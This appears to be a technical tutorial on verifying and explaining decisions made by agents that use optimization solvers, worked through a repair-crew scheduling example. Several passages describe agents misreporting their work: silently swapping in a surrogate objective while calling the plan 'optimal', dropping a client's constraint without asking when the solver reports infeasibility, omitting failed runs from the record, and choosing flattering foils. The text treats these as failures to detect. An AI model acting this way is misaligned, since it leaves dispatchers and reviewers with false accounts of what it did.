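Experts sorted the errors by where they began into eight categories: understanding the problem, reading the data, representing the decisions, fixed constraints, changes over time, uncertainty, the objective, and implementation. Implementation was the largest category for only two of the eleven models. Fixed constraints accounted for 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's errors, while the objective and the treatment of uncertainty together accounted for 69.0% of Grok 4.6's. These are shares of each model's own errors, so a large share doesn't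 mean that the model made many errors.

Asking the client more questions after drafting a plan seems to help. Depending on the model, 10.6% to 37.0% of the questions asked before any code led to a confirmed fix for a specific problem. For Hy4 Preview, 71% of the questions asked when it had a complete plan that hadn't yet passed its own checks led to such a fix. Late questions were rare and usually concerned a problem the agent had already noticed, which partly explains the higher rate. Even so, a reviewer who finds no questions after the first draft has a reason to check the assumptions more closely.

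### When the agent substitutes its own objective

A *surrogate objective* is a score that the agent optimizes in place of the client's full objective. The experts in the study by Wang and colleagues used surrogates more often than the agents did, so using one is not a sign of poor work. The experts used one on 12 tasks and still ran a general-purpose solver on ten of them.

A surrogate objective is legitimate if it only guides the search and the finished plans are still compared on the client's full objective, or if the client knows about the surrogate and accepts it. Otherwise it is an error. In one *OptArgus* example, a refrigerated delivery service wants to keep its longest route short to limit overtime and the risk of spoiled goods. The formulation minimizes total distance instead, which can leave one van with a very long route.

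Suppose the agent maximizes the number of jobs the crew completes because counting jobs is simpler than estimating their values. At most two jobs fit into ten hours, and four plans complete two, with values from 82 to 100. If the agent happens to return office B and the school, the plan is optimal for this surrogate objective, but its value is 18 below the best.

An honest explanation would state both objectives and why the agent used the simpler one. It would also give the plan's value on the client's objective, 82, and make clear that "optimal" refers only to the number of jobs. If the best possible value is unknown, as it may be on a large problem, the explanation should say that too.

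The discussion above concerns objectives that differ from the request. A separate problem is that an objective can match the request perfectly and still not be what people want.

### When the solver finds no solution

An agent may also change the problem because the solver couldn't solve the original one. In Xie's system, the language model rewrites the code if the program hits an error, if the problem is reported as infeasible, or if it is reported as unbounded, meaning that the objective can improve without limit. The model can do this up to a set number of times, and when the solver returns an optimal solution, the system reports it to the user.

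Rewriting the code makes sense for program errors and for unbounded problems, which are usually missing a constraint. But "infeasible" may be the correct answer. If the crew has eight hours and must do exactly two jobs, no plan exists, because even the shortest pair takes nine hours. An agent that keeps rewriting the code may change "exactly two" to "at most two". The solver then returns a plan with only the hospital job and reports it as optimal. That plan may be sensible, but the dispatcher asked for two jobs and should decide whether to drop that condition.

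Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) studied this kind of repair in *OptiRepair*, using 976 supply-chain problems. They damaged working formulations, for instance by setting a factory's capacity far below demand. The agent could ask the solver for a conflict set, a group of constraints that can't all be satisfied together but could be if any one were removed. It could then loosen or delete constraints, alter limits or change the objective. This stage ended as soon as the solver reported an optimal solution.

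About a quarter of the repairs that restored feasibility broke basic principles of supply-chain planning. For example, loosening a capacity limit can let one stage of the chain order ten times what it can physically handle. Ao and colleagues therefore added five checks for problems such as orders swinging much more widely than they should as they pass from the shop back to the factory. The best of 22 general-purpose models reached a feasible and sensible plan in 42.2% of cases, while two small models trained for the task together reached 81.7%.

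The researchers knew that every one of these formulations contained a planted error, so repair was the right response. An agent at work doesn't know whether its formulation contains an error. Passing the five checks shows only that the new plan looks like a reasonable supply-chain plan, and it might still ignore a limit that the client has. Plans for a repair crew or a school district would need their own checks.

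Constraints can also weaken without the solver reporting a problem. If the agent replaces a hard limit with a penalty, the solver will break the limit whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Li and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the level in a tank must never fall below a safety limit. If the penalty is too small, the cheapest plan lets the level fall below it. Suppose the agent allows the crew overtime at a penalty of 12 per hour. The best plan becomes the hospital and an office in 11 hours, worth 116 − 12 = 104, and the crew works an hour that nobody approved. The penalty must be above 16 to rule this out.

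The record should therefore include the first infeasible result, the conflicting constraints, and each change, with its old and new limits and whether a person approved it. The dispatcher could then read: "No two jobs fit into eight hours. The agent dropped the two-job rule without asking and sent the crew to the hospital." If the record omitted the failed run, the explanation would be that the hospital was the best plan, and the dispatcher would have no reason to ask about the second job.

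## Checking whether the answer is optimal, nearly optimal or tied

Once the formulation and the code match the request, someone has to check what the solver proved about its answer. An explanation can safely say "The two offices were the best plan" only if the solver finished its search. If a time limit stopped the search, or several plans share the best total, the explanation has to be different.

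### What the solver's status means

Along with any solution, a solver returns a *status*. The names vary between programs, but most come down to one of these:

| Status | What an explanation can say | What it can't say |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No feasible plan is worth more, up to a small tolerance | That this is the only best plan |
| Stopped at a limit, with a plan | This is the best plan the solver found, and no plan can beat the bound | That the alternatives are worse |
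| Stopped at a limit, without a plan | The solver found no plan in the time it had | That no plan exists |
| Infeasible | No plan meets all the constraints in the formulation | That people asked for something impossible |
| Unbounded | The formulation puts no ceiling on the objective | What the crew should do |

The *optimality gap* is the distance between the best solution found and the proven limit on how good any solution can be, usually given as a percentage of the value found. Suppose the solver reaches its time limit on the crew's problem when its best solution is the hospital and the school (A and D), worth 98, and its only bound is the 106 from the linear relaxation. The gap is (106 − 98)/98, or about 8.2%.

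If an office manager then asks why nobody came, the agent can truthfully say that the hospital and the school were the best plan the solver found before time ran out, and that a better plan might exist, though none can be worth more than 106. It would be false to say that the two offices were worth less, because they are worth 100 and the solver hadn't found that plan.

The gap limits the possible loss to 8 here, but the real loss is only 2. If the solver had found the two offices and then stopped with the same bound, it would have reported a gap of 6% for a plan that was already the best.

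Even a status of "optimal" allows a small gap. In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), Hojny, Besançon and colleagues tested their solver SCIP and counted a nonlinear problem as solved once the gap fell to 0.01%. A gap that small makes no difference to the crew, whose totals are whole numbers, but on a billion-dollar plan it is $100,000. Constraints have a tolerance too, typically about one part in a million. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) warns that nonlinear solvers can use this tolerance to improve the objective. Some of the improvements it reports were about as small as the tolerance, so its final solutions had to pass a check with no tolerance.

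The record should show how long the solver actually had, because an agent working to a deadline could give it less time than the nominal limit. Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, set a nominal limit of 150 seconds for checking each of a series of proofs, and four of them seemed too hard to check. The program had stopped checking one of the four after 123 seconds, because that was all that remained of an overall limit. Without the limit, all four passed.

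### When the status is wrong

Pandey points out that a claim of optimality has two parts. If a solver reports that a plan worth 100 is optimal, anyone can confirm that the plan exists by adding up its hours and values, but the only evidence that nothing better exists is the solver's report. A claim that a problem is infeasible also rests on that report alone. The French laboratory CRIL, which runs a yearly contest for solvers, warns in *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) that it can verify any solution a program returns, but that an unproven answer of "no solution" is not reliable.

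Such errors do happen. *PDLP* (2025) reports that a solver for very large linear problems wrongly classified two solvable test problems as infeasible. A stricter tolerance corrected one result, and a small numerical error probably caused the other. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that proof checking on four problems exposed nine times when Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, incorrectly reported solutions as optimal.

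Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and a slightly infeasible solution can make branch and bound discard a case it should have kept. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) found that tightening the tolerance removed many errors but left some, and made one previously verifiable result impossible to verify. If a lot depends on the answer, running a different solver on the same problem is an easy extra check.

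### Ties

With 11 hours, the crew can go to the hospital and either office B or office C, and both plans are worth 116. If the crew goes to B, the people in office C may ask why. The objective doesn't favor B, since the two offices take the same time and have the same value. The true reason is that the two plans tied and the solver returned one of them, but a language model may well invent a better-sounding one.

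This can happen with the solver based on dynamic programming, which considers jobs in the order listed. Suppose it replaces a plan only when it finds one worth more. After it considers B, its best 11-hour plan is A and B, worth 116. Adding C produces another plan worth 116, so the solver keeps B. If the agent had listed C before B, the crew would have gone to C. "Office B came first in the list" is therefore a faithful explanation, and rerunning the solver with the two lines swapped would confirm it.

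Tie-breaking isn't always so easy to trace. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) describes a school with three free places and five applicants, including twins who will only attend together. The school can fill its places with the three other children, or with the twins and any one of the three, so there are four tied solutions. Under their default settings, Gurobi and another commercial solver, CPLEX, always chose the three other children, whatever the order of the variables, although nobody had decided to exclude the twins.

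### Why another run can give another plan

Small accidents of this kind also affect how long a search takes. The linear relaxation of a problem can have several optimal solutions with different fractions, and *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) explains that the solver may split the problem differently depending on which one it finds. The random seed (a number that sets the solver's arbitrary choices), the order of the constraints or the computer can change which one it finds, as can a new version of the solver that breaks ties differently.

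Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Solvers Get Moody*, using 1,009 standard test problems. They ran SCIP 100 times on each problem with a four-hour limit, changing only the seed, which also changed the order of variables and constraints. On many problems, SCIP performed much the same every time. On another, most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 reached the time limit. One problem had been unsolved when they began, and two of its 100 runs proved a solution optimal, one in about two minutes and the other in nearly three hours.

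These figures describe running times and gaps, not which plan the solver returned. But under a time limit, a slower search can lead to a different plan or a weaker status. *Mixed-integer programming formulations for the quadratic bin packing problem* (2026) gives results for five seeds. With one of its formulations, Gurobi solved 400 problems to optimality under at least one seed but only 376 under all five, so for 24 problems the seed determined whether the answer could be called optimal.

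Repeating a run with the same input, settings and software normally gives the same answer. A time limit in seconds can change the answer, because a busy computer gets less done before the limit. To reproduce a decision, a reviewer needs the random seed and the order of the input as well as the equations.

### Separating forced choices from arbitrary ones

Demeulemeester and colleagues give a simple way to find which parts of a plan the objective requires. They solve the problem once, then reverse each yes-or-no choice in turn and solve again. If the best total stays the same, that choice was arbitrary. With n choices, this takes at most n + 1 runs.

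For the crew with 11 hours, suppose the first run returns A and B, worth 116.

| Reversed choice | Best plan now | Total | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out A | B and C | 100 | Every best plan includes A |
| Leave out B | A and C | 116 | B is arbitrary |
| Include C | A and C | 116 | C is arbitrary |
| Include D | A and D | 98 | No best plan includes D |

"Why the hospital?" and "why not the school?" have answers in the objective. "Why office B?" doesn't.

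The test can mislead if the formulation includes constraints that rule out interchangeable solutions, which programmers often add to speed up a search. For example, a constraint might allow the crew to visit office C only if it also visits B. This doesn't change the best total, but forcing C into the plan then forces B in as well, which leaves no time for the hospital and lowers the total to 100. It would wrongly appear that the objective rules out office C. Anyone running the test should remove such constraints first.

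The choice among tied solutions can have important consequences. In a kidney exchange, patients whose donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and the objective is usually to maximize the number of transplants. Demeulemeester and colleagues tested simulated exchanges with 70 patient-donor pairs. On average, 29.5 patients received a kidney in some of the optimal solutions but not in all of them. Finding one optimal solution took about 0.03 seconds, and determining whether each patient received a kidney in all, some or none of them took about one second.

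When a tie affects people, the organization can hold a lottery. One method puts the people in random order and goes down the list, each time keeping only the best solutions that include the next person, or skipping that person if none do. Shuffling the input and running the solver is a poor substitute. In almost all the 70-pair exchanges, shuffling gave the unluckiest patient less than 5% of the chance of selection that the fairest possible lottery would guarantee everyone. The random-order method always gave at least 40% of that chance. It also makes the result easy to explain, because a random draw chose between the tied solutions.

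### Listing plans that are nearly as good

A plan that scores slightly below the optimum may be much better in ways the objective leaves out. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example in which the only optimal solution scores 100 on the objective and 1 on a second concern. Accepting a 1% lower objective score raises the second score from 1 to 100.

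To list such plans, solve the problem, add a constraint that excludes only the solution just found, and solve again. *Differentiable Distributionally Robust Optimization Layers* (2024) sets out this loop for problems with yes-or-no choices. After the ten-hour problem returns the two offices, the new constraint is:

a + (1 − b) + (1 − c) + d ≥ 1

The left side is 0 for B and C together and at least 1 for every other selection. The next run returns the hospital and the school, worth 98. Excluding that plan too leaves a best total of 82. So exactly two plans are within 2% of the best, and they have no job in common. The hospital's manager would probably want to know that repairing the generator would have lowered the total by two points out of 100, especially since those points are estimates.

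The loop also shows whether a solution is unique because, as Viens and colleagues note, an exhaustive search that finds only one optimal solution proves there are no others. But the list of tied solutions can become very long. If ten crews each choose independently between two identical offices, there are 1,024 tied plans. Reversing one choice at a time is then more practical, and it also works for near-ties if you accept any total above a chosen threshold.

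Gurobi and CPLEX can collect alternative solutions in a "solution pool", but Viens and colleagues describe the solvers' methods for doing this as effectively a black box. *Finding Pathways in Reaction Networks guided by Energy Barriers* (2025), which searches for chains of chemical reactions, also calls the process "often opaque". The paper uses its own loop, which rejects any pathway that merely adds steps to an earlier one. An agent can justifiably say that no other plan comes close only if the search for alternatives was exhaustive.

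### Proofs that a program can check

Some solvers can write a *certificate*, a file of reasoning that a separate program checks step by step. The checker is much simpler than the solver, and nobody has to trust the solver's own report. For integer problems, SCIP uses a format called VIPR. The file contains the exact problem, the solution, the claimed bounds and a derivation. As Hojny and colleagues explain, the derivation can use only three kinds of argument: adding up multiples of known constraints, rounding a limit when the other side must be a whole number, and splitting into cases. The proof for the crew's ten-hour problem needs all three:

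- Without A, the time limit is 5b + 5c + 4d ≤ 10. Multiplying by 10 gives 50b + 50c + 40d ≤ 100. Since d can't be negative, the value 50b + 50c + 32d is at most 100 too.
- With A, four hours remain, so 5b + 5c + 4d ≤ 4. It follows that b + c ≤ 0.8, and since b and c are whole numbers, b + c ≤ 0. Only D can join A, for a total of at most 66 + 32 = 98.
- The crew either does A or doesn't, so no plan exceeds 100.

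VeriPB is a similar system for problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. Researchers also use it for constraint solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of rules. A second program, CakePB, makes the final check and comes with a mathematical proof that it is correct. Even when the search is unfinished, a VeriPB proof can show that the best value lies between two limits, such as 98 and 106 in the crew's interrupted run.

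Writing the proof usually adds little to the solving time, but checking it can take much longer than solving the problem. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, by Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, reports some of the best results. Writing proofs added a median of 2.7% to the running time of the solver RoundingSat, and checking them took a median of 1.43 times as long as solving. Ten of the 555 solved problems could not be verified because the proof or the checker ran out of disk space or memory. In the hitting-set tests that exposed Gurobi's errors, checking took a median of nearly six times as long as solving. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a figure of about 43 times for another kind of solver and describes that as too slow for practical use.

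Certificates for general integer problems also take longer to produce, because the solver SCIP has to work in exact arithmetic, which was roughly ten times slower than its normal mode. With a two-hour limit, the exact mode finished 161 test runs and the normal mode finished 342.

A valid certificate may still leave part of the work unproved. Solvers usually simplify a problem before the main search, and SCIP's certificate covers only the simplified version, plus a check that the final solution is feasible in the original. A certificate also doesn't show that the formulation matches the request, so a proof based on a mistyped number would still pass. *RPX* (2026) certifies the relation between two formulations, which is useful when an agent rewrites one to make it faster, but it leaves the translation from ordinary language to a separate check. Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, uses "certificate"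 in a weaker sense, for a record of which analyses a model supports, and says explicitly that this isn't a certificate of optimality.

Even a complete proof may not help the person asking. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) produced certificates totalling 14 GB for one case of a mathematical conjecture. A program checked them in about 33 minutes of computing time, but no person could read them. A short proof can be just as unhelpful. If the crew has 11 hours, a checker would accept a proof that visiting A and B is optimal, and also a proof that visiting A and C is optimal. Neither proof would explain to the people in office C why the crew went to B.

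## Answering why this option was chosen and not that one

A proof of optimality rules out every other plan at once, but people usually ask about one alternative. For example, the hospital's manager wants to know why the crew went to two offices and not to the generator. The alternative a person asks about is called the *foil*, which here is any plan that includes the hospital. An agent can answer by adding the foil as a constraint and running the solver again.

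### The price of a foil

In the ten-hour problem, the agent adds the constraint a = 1, which forces job A into the plan, and changes nothing else. The solver now returns the hospital and the school, worth 98, so the foil is worth 2 less than the original plan of two offices, worth 100. Comparing the two plans again shows the reason, which is that only the school fits into the time that job A leaves.

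Other questions work the same way. "Why not this job?" forces the job into the plan, and "why this job?" forbids it.

| Question | Added constraints | Best plan that meets them | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not the hospital? | a = 1 | Hospital and school, 98 | 2 |
| Why office B? | b = 0 | Hospital and school, 98 | 2 |
| Why not the school in place of office B, with office C as before? | b = 0, c = 1, d = 1 | Office C and school, 82 | 18 |
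| Why not the hospital and office B? | a = 1, b = 1 | None | No price |

Both runs have to finish searching. If the second stops early, the agent may compare the two offices with a poor hospital plan and overstate how much worse choosing the hospital would be. If the first stops early, the foil can turn out to be better than the plan. For example, the interrupted run ended with the hospital and the school. A second run with job B forced into the plan would produce the two offices, and the agent would have to admit that it had missed a better plan.

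The price is calculated on the assumption that the formulation is correct, including the values of 66 and 50, so a surprising price can also be a reason to recheck the objective.

### Reasons instead of a price

The price shows how close the decision was, but the manager may care more about what prevented the other option from being chosen. In *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025) consider numerical comparisons undesirable in explanations, and their method, X-MILP, returns reasons instead.

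X-MILP looks for any plan, not necessarily the best one, that includes the foil (the alternative the user asked about), meets the original constraints and is worth at least as much as the optimal plan. Usually no such plan exists, and the solver then extracts a conflict set, in which every constraint is needed for the conflict. Those constraints are the reasons the foil wasn't chosen.

Suppose someone asks for the hospital and office B together. The two jobs take 11 hours, so the foil conflicts with the ten-hour limit alone. The requirement of at least 100 isn't part of the conflict, so the answer is that there isn't time for both jobs.

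The hospital alone fits into ten hours, so the manager needs a different answer. The crew could do the hospital and the school if there were no value requirement, or the hospital and an office, for a total value of 116, if there were no time limit. The conflict set therefore contains the foil, the time limit and the requirement of at least 100. The agent can tell the manager, "No plan that includes the hospital and fits into ten hours is worth at least 100."

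The result is different under the 11-hour limit, where offices B and C tie. If the crew went to the hospital and B, and the people in C ask why, the agent requires b = 0, c = 1 and a value of at least 116. The hospital and office C meet all of these conditions, so there is no conflict, and the foil is as good as the plan. If the agent instead required more than 116, the solver would find a conflict with the 11-hour limit, and the agent might give the limit as the reason for choosing B when the two options were really tied.

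Reasons can also mislead if the manager isn't told how much value the alternative would lose. If the hospital job were worth only 40, the best plan that includes it would be worth 72, which is 28 less than the chosen plan, but the conflict set would contain the same three conditions. It makes sense to give the manager both the conflict set and the difference in value.

A conflict set also depends on what counts as a possible reason. Lera-Leri and colleagues count only the constraints that link variables, such as the time limit. Fischetti (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, also counts the whole-number requirements and the upper and lower limits on single variables. Counting these adds three constraints to the hospital's conflict set. It includes the all-or-nothing rule for each office job, because the crew could otherwise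 do the hospital and four-fifths of an office for 106. It also includes the trivial fact that the crew can't do a negative amount of work at the school. The all-or-nothing rule for the school isn't needed, since even the complete school job only brings the total to 98.

The manager may want to dispute the all-or-nothing rule for the offices, which the agent chose when it wrote the formulation. A conflict set containing only the foil, the time limit and the value requirement would leave that rule out. Listing every such rule needn't make the answer too long. In the test problems where Fischetti's upper and lower estimates of the smallest conflict set agreed, the conflict depended on a median of 12% of the whole-number requirements.

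### How to find a conflict set

The *deletion filter* is the simplest method. It starts with constraints that can't all hold and removes them one at a time, checking after each removal whether the rest can hold together. If they can, the removed constraint is part of the conflict and goes back in. If they can't, it stays out. After one pass through the list, the remaining constraints form a conflict set.

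In the version of the crew's problem with the two extra rules (exactly two jobs, and not both the hospital and the school), the two offices are still the best plan. When the hospital's manager asks about job A, there are five conditions to test.

| Condition dropped | Can the remaining ones hold together? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the hospital job | Yes, with both offices | Put back |
| At most ten hours | Yes, with the hospital and an office | Put back |
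| Worth at least 100 | No | Leave out |
| Exactly two jobs | Yes, with the hospital alone | Put back |
| Not both the hospital and the school | Yes, with the hospital and the school | Put back |

The manager learns that the rules made the visit impossible. The hospital must be paired with a second job, only the school fits, and a rule forbids that pair.

The filter returns one conflict set even when there are several, and Chinneck (2007) points out in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* that the order of the tests determines which one. If the filter tests the two extra rules before the value requirement, it drops both, because no ten-hour plan with the hospital reaches 100 even without them. The manager would then hear that the visit wasn't worth enough. That is a correct conflict set but a bad answer, because the manager might argue for a higher value when no value would get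 the crew to the hospital. Testing the value requirement first avoids this, because the filter then drops it whenever the other constraints already make the foil impossible.

The filter is fast for linear problems because each check can start from the result of the previous one. Chinneck calls it very slow for integer problems, where each check may need a complete branch-and-bound search. Dropping constraints in groups speeds it up. If the remaining constraints can all be satisfied without a group, the filter puts the group back and tests its constraints one at a time.

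Commercial solvers have included tools for this since 1994. SCIP also offers a second tool, which finds the fewest constraints to relax so that a solution exists. An agent should use that tool carefully on a foil, because relaxing the constraint a = 1 makes the problem solvable in one step but only removes the option the manager asked about.

### Reasons for a project schedule

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried X-MILP on project schedules, in which activities share limited resources and some can't start until others finish. In their example, the shortest possible schedule for 30 activities takes 43 time units, and someone asks why activity 24 doesn't finish before time 41. The method requires activity 24 to finish by time 40 and the project to take at most 43 time units, and then extracts a conflict set.

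The resulting list of constraints is shown as a diagram. A template turns each constraint into a sentence, for example that one activity must finish before another starts or that a resource is scarce at a certain time. A line joins any two constraints that share a variable. The diagram is provably connected. If it split into separate pieces, each piece could be satisfied by itself, and because the pieces share no variables, they could all be satisfied together, so there would be no conflict. A reader can therefore follow a chain of reasons from the question to the obstacle.

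An expert has to write the templates and the translations of questions for each kind of problem. Chinneck's paper *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis* (1997) had already divided the work between algorithms, which isolate the conflict, and "humans or artificially intelligent assistants", who explain it. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) combines such conflict sets with a language model.

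Lera-Leri and colleagues measured how long explanations took to compute for 1,440 scheduling problems with 30 to 90 activities. They generated eight types of question for each problem, which gave 11,520 conflict sets. The median explanation took 3.3 seconds, while the median schedule took 31.2 seconds, and more than three-quarters of the explanations took less than a minute. They also tested 240 auctions, where the solver picks the combination of bids that brings in the most money. With 20 or 50 bids, explanations took at most a few hundredths of a second on average. With 100 or 200 bids, explanations for one type of auction took about 550 seconds each, 20 times as long as finding the winners.

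They also compared the conflict sets from the commercial solver CPLEX with the smallest possible ones, because smaller sets are easier to read. The two were the same size in about 70% of cases, and the smallest set had more than two fewer constraints in only 7%. Finding the smallest set took about 40,000 times as long on average, so the solver's first answer is good enough for problems like these. They didn't show the diagrams to any users, so we don't know whether people find them easier to follow than a list.

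### Decisions that affect many people

When a plan divides something scarce among many people, the reason one person missed out usually involves what others received. *Explaining Preference-Driven Schedules* (Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues, 2022) describes EXPRES, which explains how the bank J.P. Morgan assigned a limited number of desks to its staff. The bank ranks preferences in four levels: a minimum number of days in the office, then meetings, then days with particular colleagues, then favourite weekdays. The schedule satisfies as many preferences as possible at the top level, then at the next, and so on.

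In the EXPRES example, Edith asks why she has no desk on Thursday, her favourite day. EXPRES gives one reason for each of the five desks: the person sitting there has a satisfied preference that ranks at least as high as Edith's. Three people needed the day to reach their minimum, one had meetings and one had arranged to work with a colleague. Choosing the reasons is also a small optimization problem, in which the solver picks the highest-ranked ones available.

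These reasons can be accurate and still not explain the decision, because EXPRES doesn't solve the problem again with Edith assigned a desk. Suppose there is one desk on Thursday, and Edith and a colleague have identical preferences, including a meeting that day and a liking for Thursdays. The colleague gets the desk. It would count as a valid explanation in EXPRES that the colleague had a meeting and that meetings rank above favourite days, but Edith had a meeting too. Solving again with Edith at the desk would have shown that the two schedules scored equally.

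To test EXPRES, Pozanco and colleagues asked ten people who had made schedules with the bank's tool to explain two cases in writing. They took about three minutes per explanation, while EXPRES needed less than a second, and none of their explanations gave a valid reason for every desk. For each case, 28 employees then saw three explanations from EXPRES and three written by people, and picked the three they found most satisfying. The EXPRES explanations received 55 of the 84 picks in one case and 51 in the other. The most popular human explanation in both cases was the vaguest one, which said little more than that too many people had wanted the same day.

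A later system from an overlapping group, CMAoE, does solve the problem again. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) adapted it from work on automated planning in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*. CMAoE forces the foil into the plan and counts how many choices differ from the original plan. Its objective combines the plan's value with a penalty for each change, because more changes make the explanation longer.

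The weights on value and changes can alter the answer. If value comes first, the crew's best plan with the hospital is to visit the hospital and the school, which lowers the plan's value by 2 and changes all four choices. If few changes come first, the crew visits the hospital alone, which changes only three choices but lowers the value by 34. It would be wrong to report 34 as the loss required to visit the hospital. In tests with 100 questions for each of four kinds of problem, the two settings gave the same loss and the same number of changes for 67 packing questions but only 9 delivery-route questions. The researchers put value first in their studies with people.

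In one scenario, seven people share a storage room with 55 units of space, and the participant plays Tal, who gets room for a computer and a fan but not for a bed. The full explanation lists what would change if the bed were included. The bed takes 25 units, so seven items belonging to five people, including Tal, would have to be removed. Those items are worth 17 and the bed is worth 4, so the total value would fall by 13.

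The first study had 207 computer science students, each of whom saw two or three scenarios. The researchers made every outcome deliberately bad for the participant. Some participants then read the full explanation, some read only that the total would decrease, and some read "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". The average ratings for the storage problem, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| | Satisfaction with the outcome | Wish to complain |
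|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 1.52 | 4.32 |
| After the apology | 1.58 | 4.11 |
| After "total utility would decrease" | 2.20 | 3.79 |
| After the full explanation | 2.77 | 2.97 |

Results for wedding seating and delivery routes followed a similar pattern. In task allocation, the short explanation did about as well as the full one, and the differences between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance.

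A second study, with 40 students and graduates, compared CMAoE with a counterfactual method by Korikov and Beck, which tells people how their own data would have had to differ. On the storage problem, participants' wish to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05 with CMAoE and to 3.81 with the counterfactuals, a significant difference. Zehtabi and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction on either of the two problems they used, though they say CMAoE raised it more.

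Satisfaction with a decision isn't the same as understanding it, since someone who fully understood a bad decision might well become less satisfied. The apology was a sensible control because it shows that people weren't just responding to getting a reply. But nobody received a plausible, false explanation, so we can't tell from the study whether the explanations worked because they were true. The second study relied on participants' own ratings of their understanding. On the storage problem, they rated their understanding of how the model works at 3.95 with CMAoE and 2.67 with the counterfactuals. A better test would ask them to predict something, such as whether the crew would go to the hospital if it had an eleventh hour.

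### Vague questions, long answers and convenient foils

A question in ordinary language may correspond to several constraints. With 14 hours, the crew's best plan is both offices and the school, worth 132. Someone who asks "Why the two offices?" may want to know why the crew didn't drop at least one of them, or why it didn't drop both. If the crew must drop at least one, the best alternative is the hospital and one office, worth 16 less. If it must drop both, the best alternative is the hospital and the school, worth 34 less. Lera-Leri and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity with the question of why a group of activities finishes at a certain time. Their list of question types requires at least one activity to move, while their text requires all of them to move.

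"Why did you skip us today?" is ambiguous in another way. Geibinger and colleagues distinguish between comparing a case with how it could have turned out and comparing two actual cases. The hospital's manager may be asking why the crew didn't come today when it could have, or why it didn't come today when it did last Tuesday. If the answer to the second question is that the crew had 11 hours on Tuesday, the agent can find it only by comparing the two days' data, not by adding a foil to today's problem. The agent can prevent many of these misunderstandings by restating the question before answering it, for example as "I'll compare today's plan with the best plan for today that includes the hospital."

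Conflict sets can also be too long to read. Fischetti studied problems that had no solution to begin with, and the smallest conflict set contained 9 of 335 elements in one problem and 323 of 326 in another. A solver may also fail to return the smallest set. In a third problem, Gurobi's conflict-finding tool followed by a deletion filter typically returned a set of 253 elements, although Fischetti found one with 67. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter proved that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly on every large problem.

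A long conflict can sometimes be condensed into a form that anyone can follow. Chinneck gives an example from a flow network with 22 equations and five limits on single variables. Adding up the equations cancels nearly all the variables and leaves one requirement, that four links carry at least 60,342 units between them. But the limits on those links add up to only 53,886.

Another approach is to separate what people can change from what they can't. Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* describes a factory that can make ten units of a product today, while one customer needs eight and another needs five. The planner can't change today's capacity, so the guide treats it as fixed background and reports only the two orders as the conflict. This also speeds up the search, because the solver doesn't test whether each background constraint is necessary to the conflict. Some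 may not be, so an explanation shouldn't present all of them as causes.

A very short conflict set isn't always trustworthy either. One of Fischetti's test problems contains an equation with the number 0.9, which computers store as a slightly different value. Although 0.9 × 60 + 3 = 57 is correct, no permitted whole numbers satisfy the equation exactly with the stored value, so four elements conflict purely because of rounding. When tiny errors are allowed, the smallest conflict set has 23 elements.

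The hardest problem to detect is a foil that someone chose to make the decision look good. An agent defending the two offices could truthfully say that they are worth 100 and the hospital alone is worth 66, but the hospital-only plan leaves the crew idle for four hours. EXPRES allows similar freedom in choosing reasons. With ten employees, Pozanco and colleagues found an average of 19.7 explanations per question that met their standard for soundness. They suggest using this freedom to keep a confidential meeting out of an explanation, or to give reasons that the employee will find more convincing. Protecting a colleague's privacy is a good reason to choose one true explanation over another, but an organization could use the same freedom to hide favouritism. It is safer to let the questioner choose the foil, compare the decision with the best plan that includes it, and save the added constraint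 with the answer so that someone else can repeat the comparison.

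## Measuring how the decision depends on the data

Comparing a plan with a foil shows how much worse one alternative would be on the current numbers. But many of those numbers are estimates, and people can change some of the others. The dispatcher may want to know how much an hour of overtime would improve the plan, or how wrong the hospital's value of 66 could be before the crew should go somewhere else. *Sensitivity analysis* answers such questions by calculating how a solution responds to changes in the data.

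The solver produces much of this information as it solves a linear problem, but usually not when the problem has yes-or-no choices. On the crew's problem, using the numbers from the linear relaxation instead would be misleading.

### Where shadow prices come from

The best relaxed plan does all of A and four-fifths of an office, for a total of 106. To find out what an hour is worth in that plan, pick any price y of zero or more and credit each plan with y for every hour it leaves unused. This can't lower a plan's total, because a feasible plan never uses more than ten hours. So for every relaxed plan:

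66a + 50b + 50c + 32d ≤ 66a + 50b + 50c + 32d + y(10 − 6a − 5b − 5c − 4d)

Collecting the terms for each job turns the right-hand side into:

10y + (66 − 6y)a + (50 − 5y)b + (50 − 5y)c + (32 − 4y)d

This is largest when the plan completes every job whose bracket is positive and does none of the others. Each price therefore gives an upper limit on the value of any plan. The limit is 90 + 12 + 5 + 5 = 112 at a price of 9, 100 + 6 = 106 at 10, and 110 at 11.

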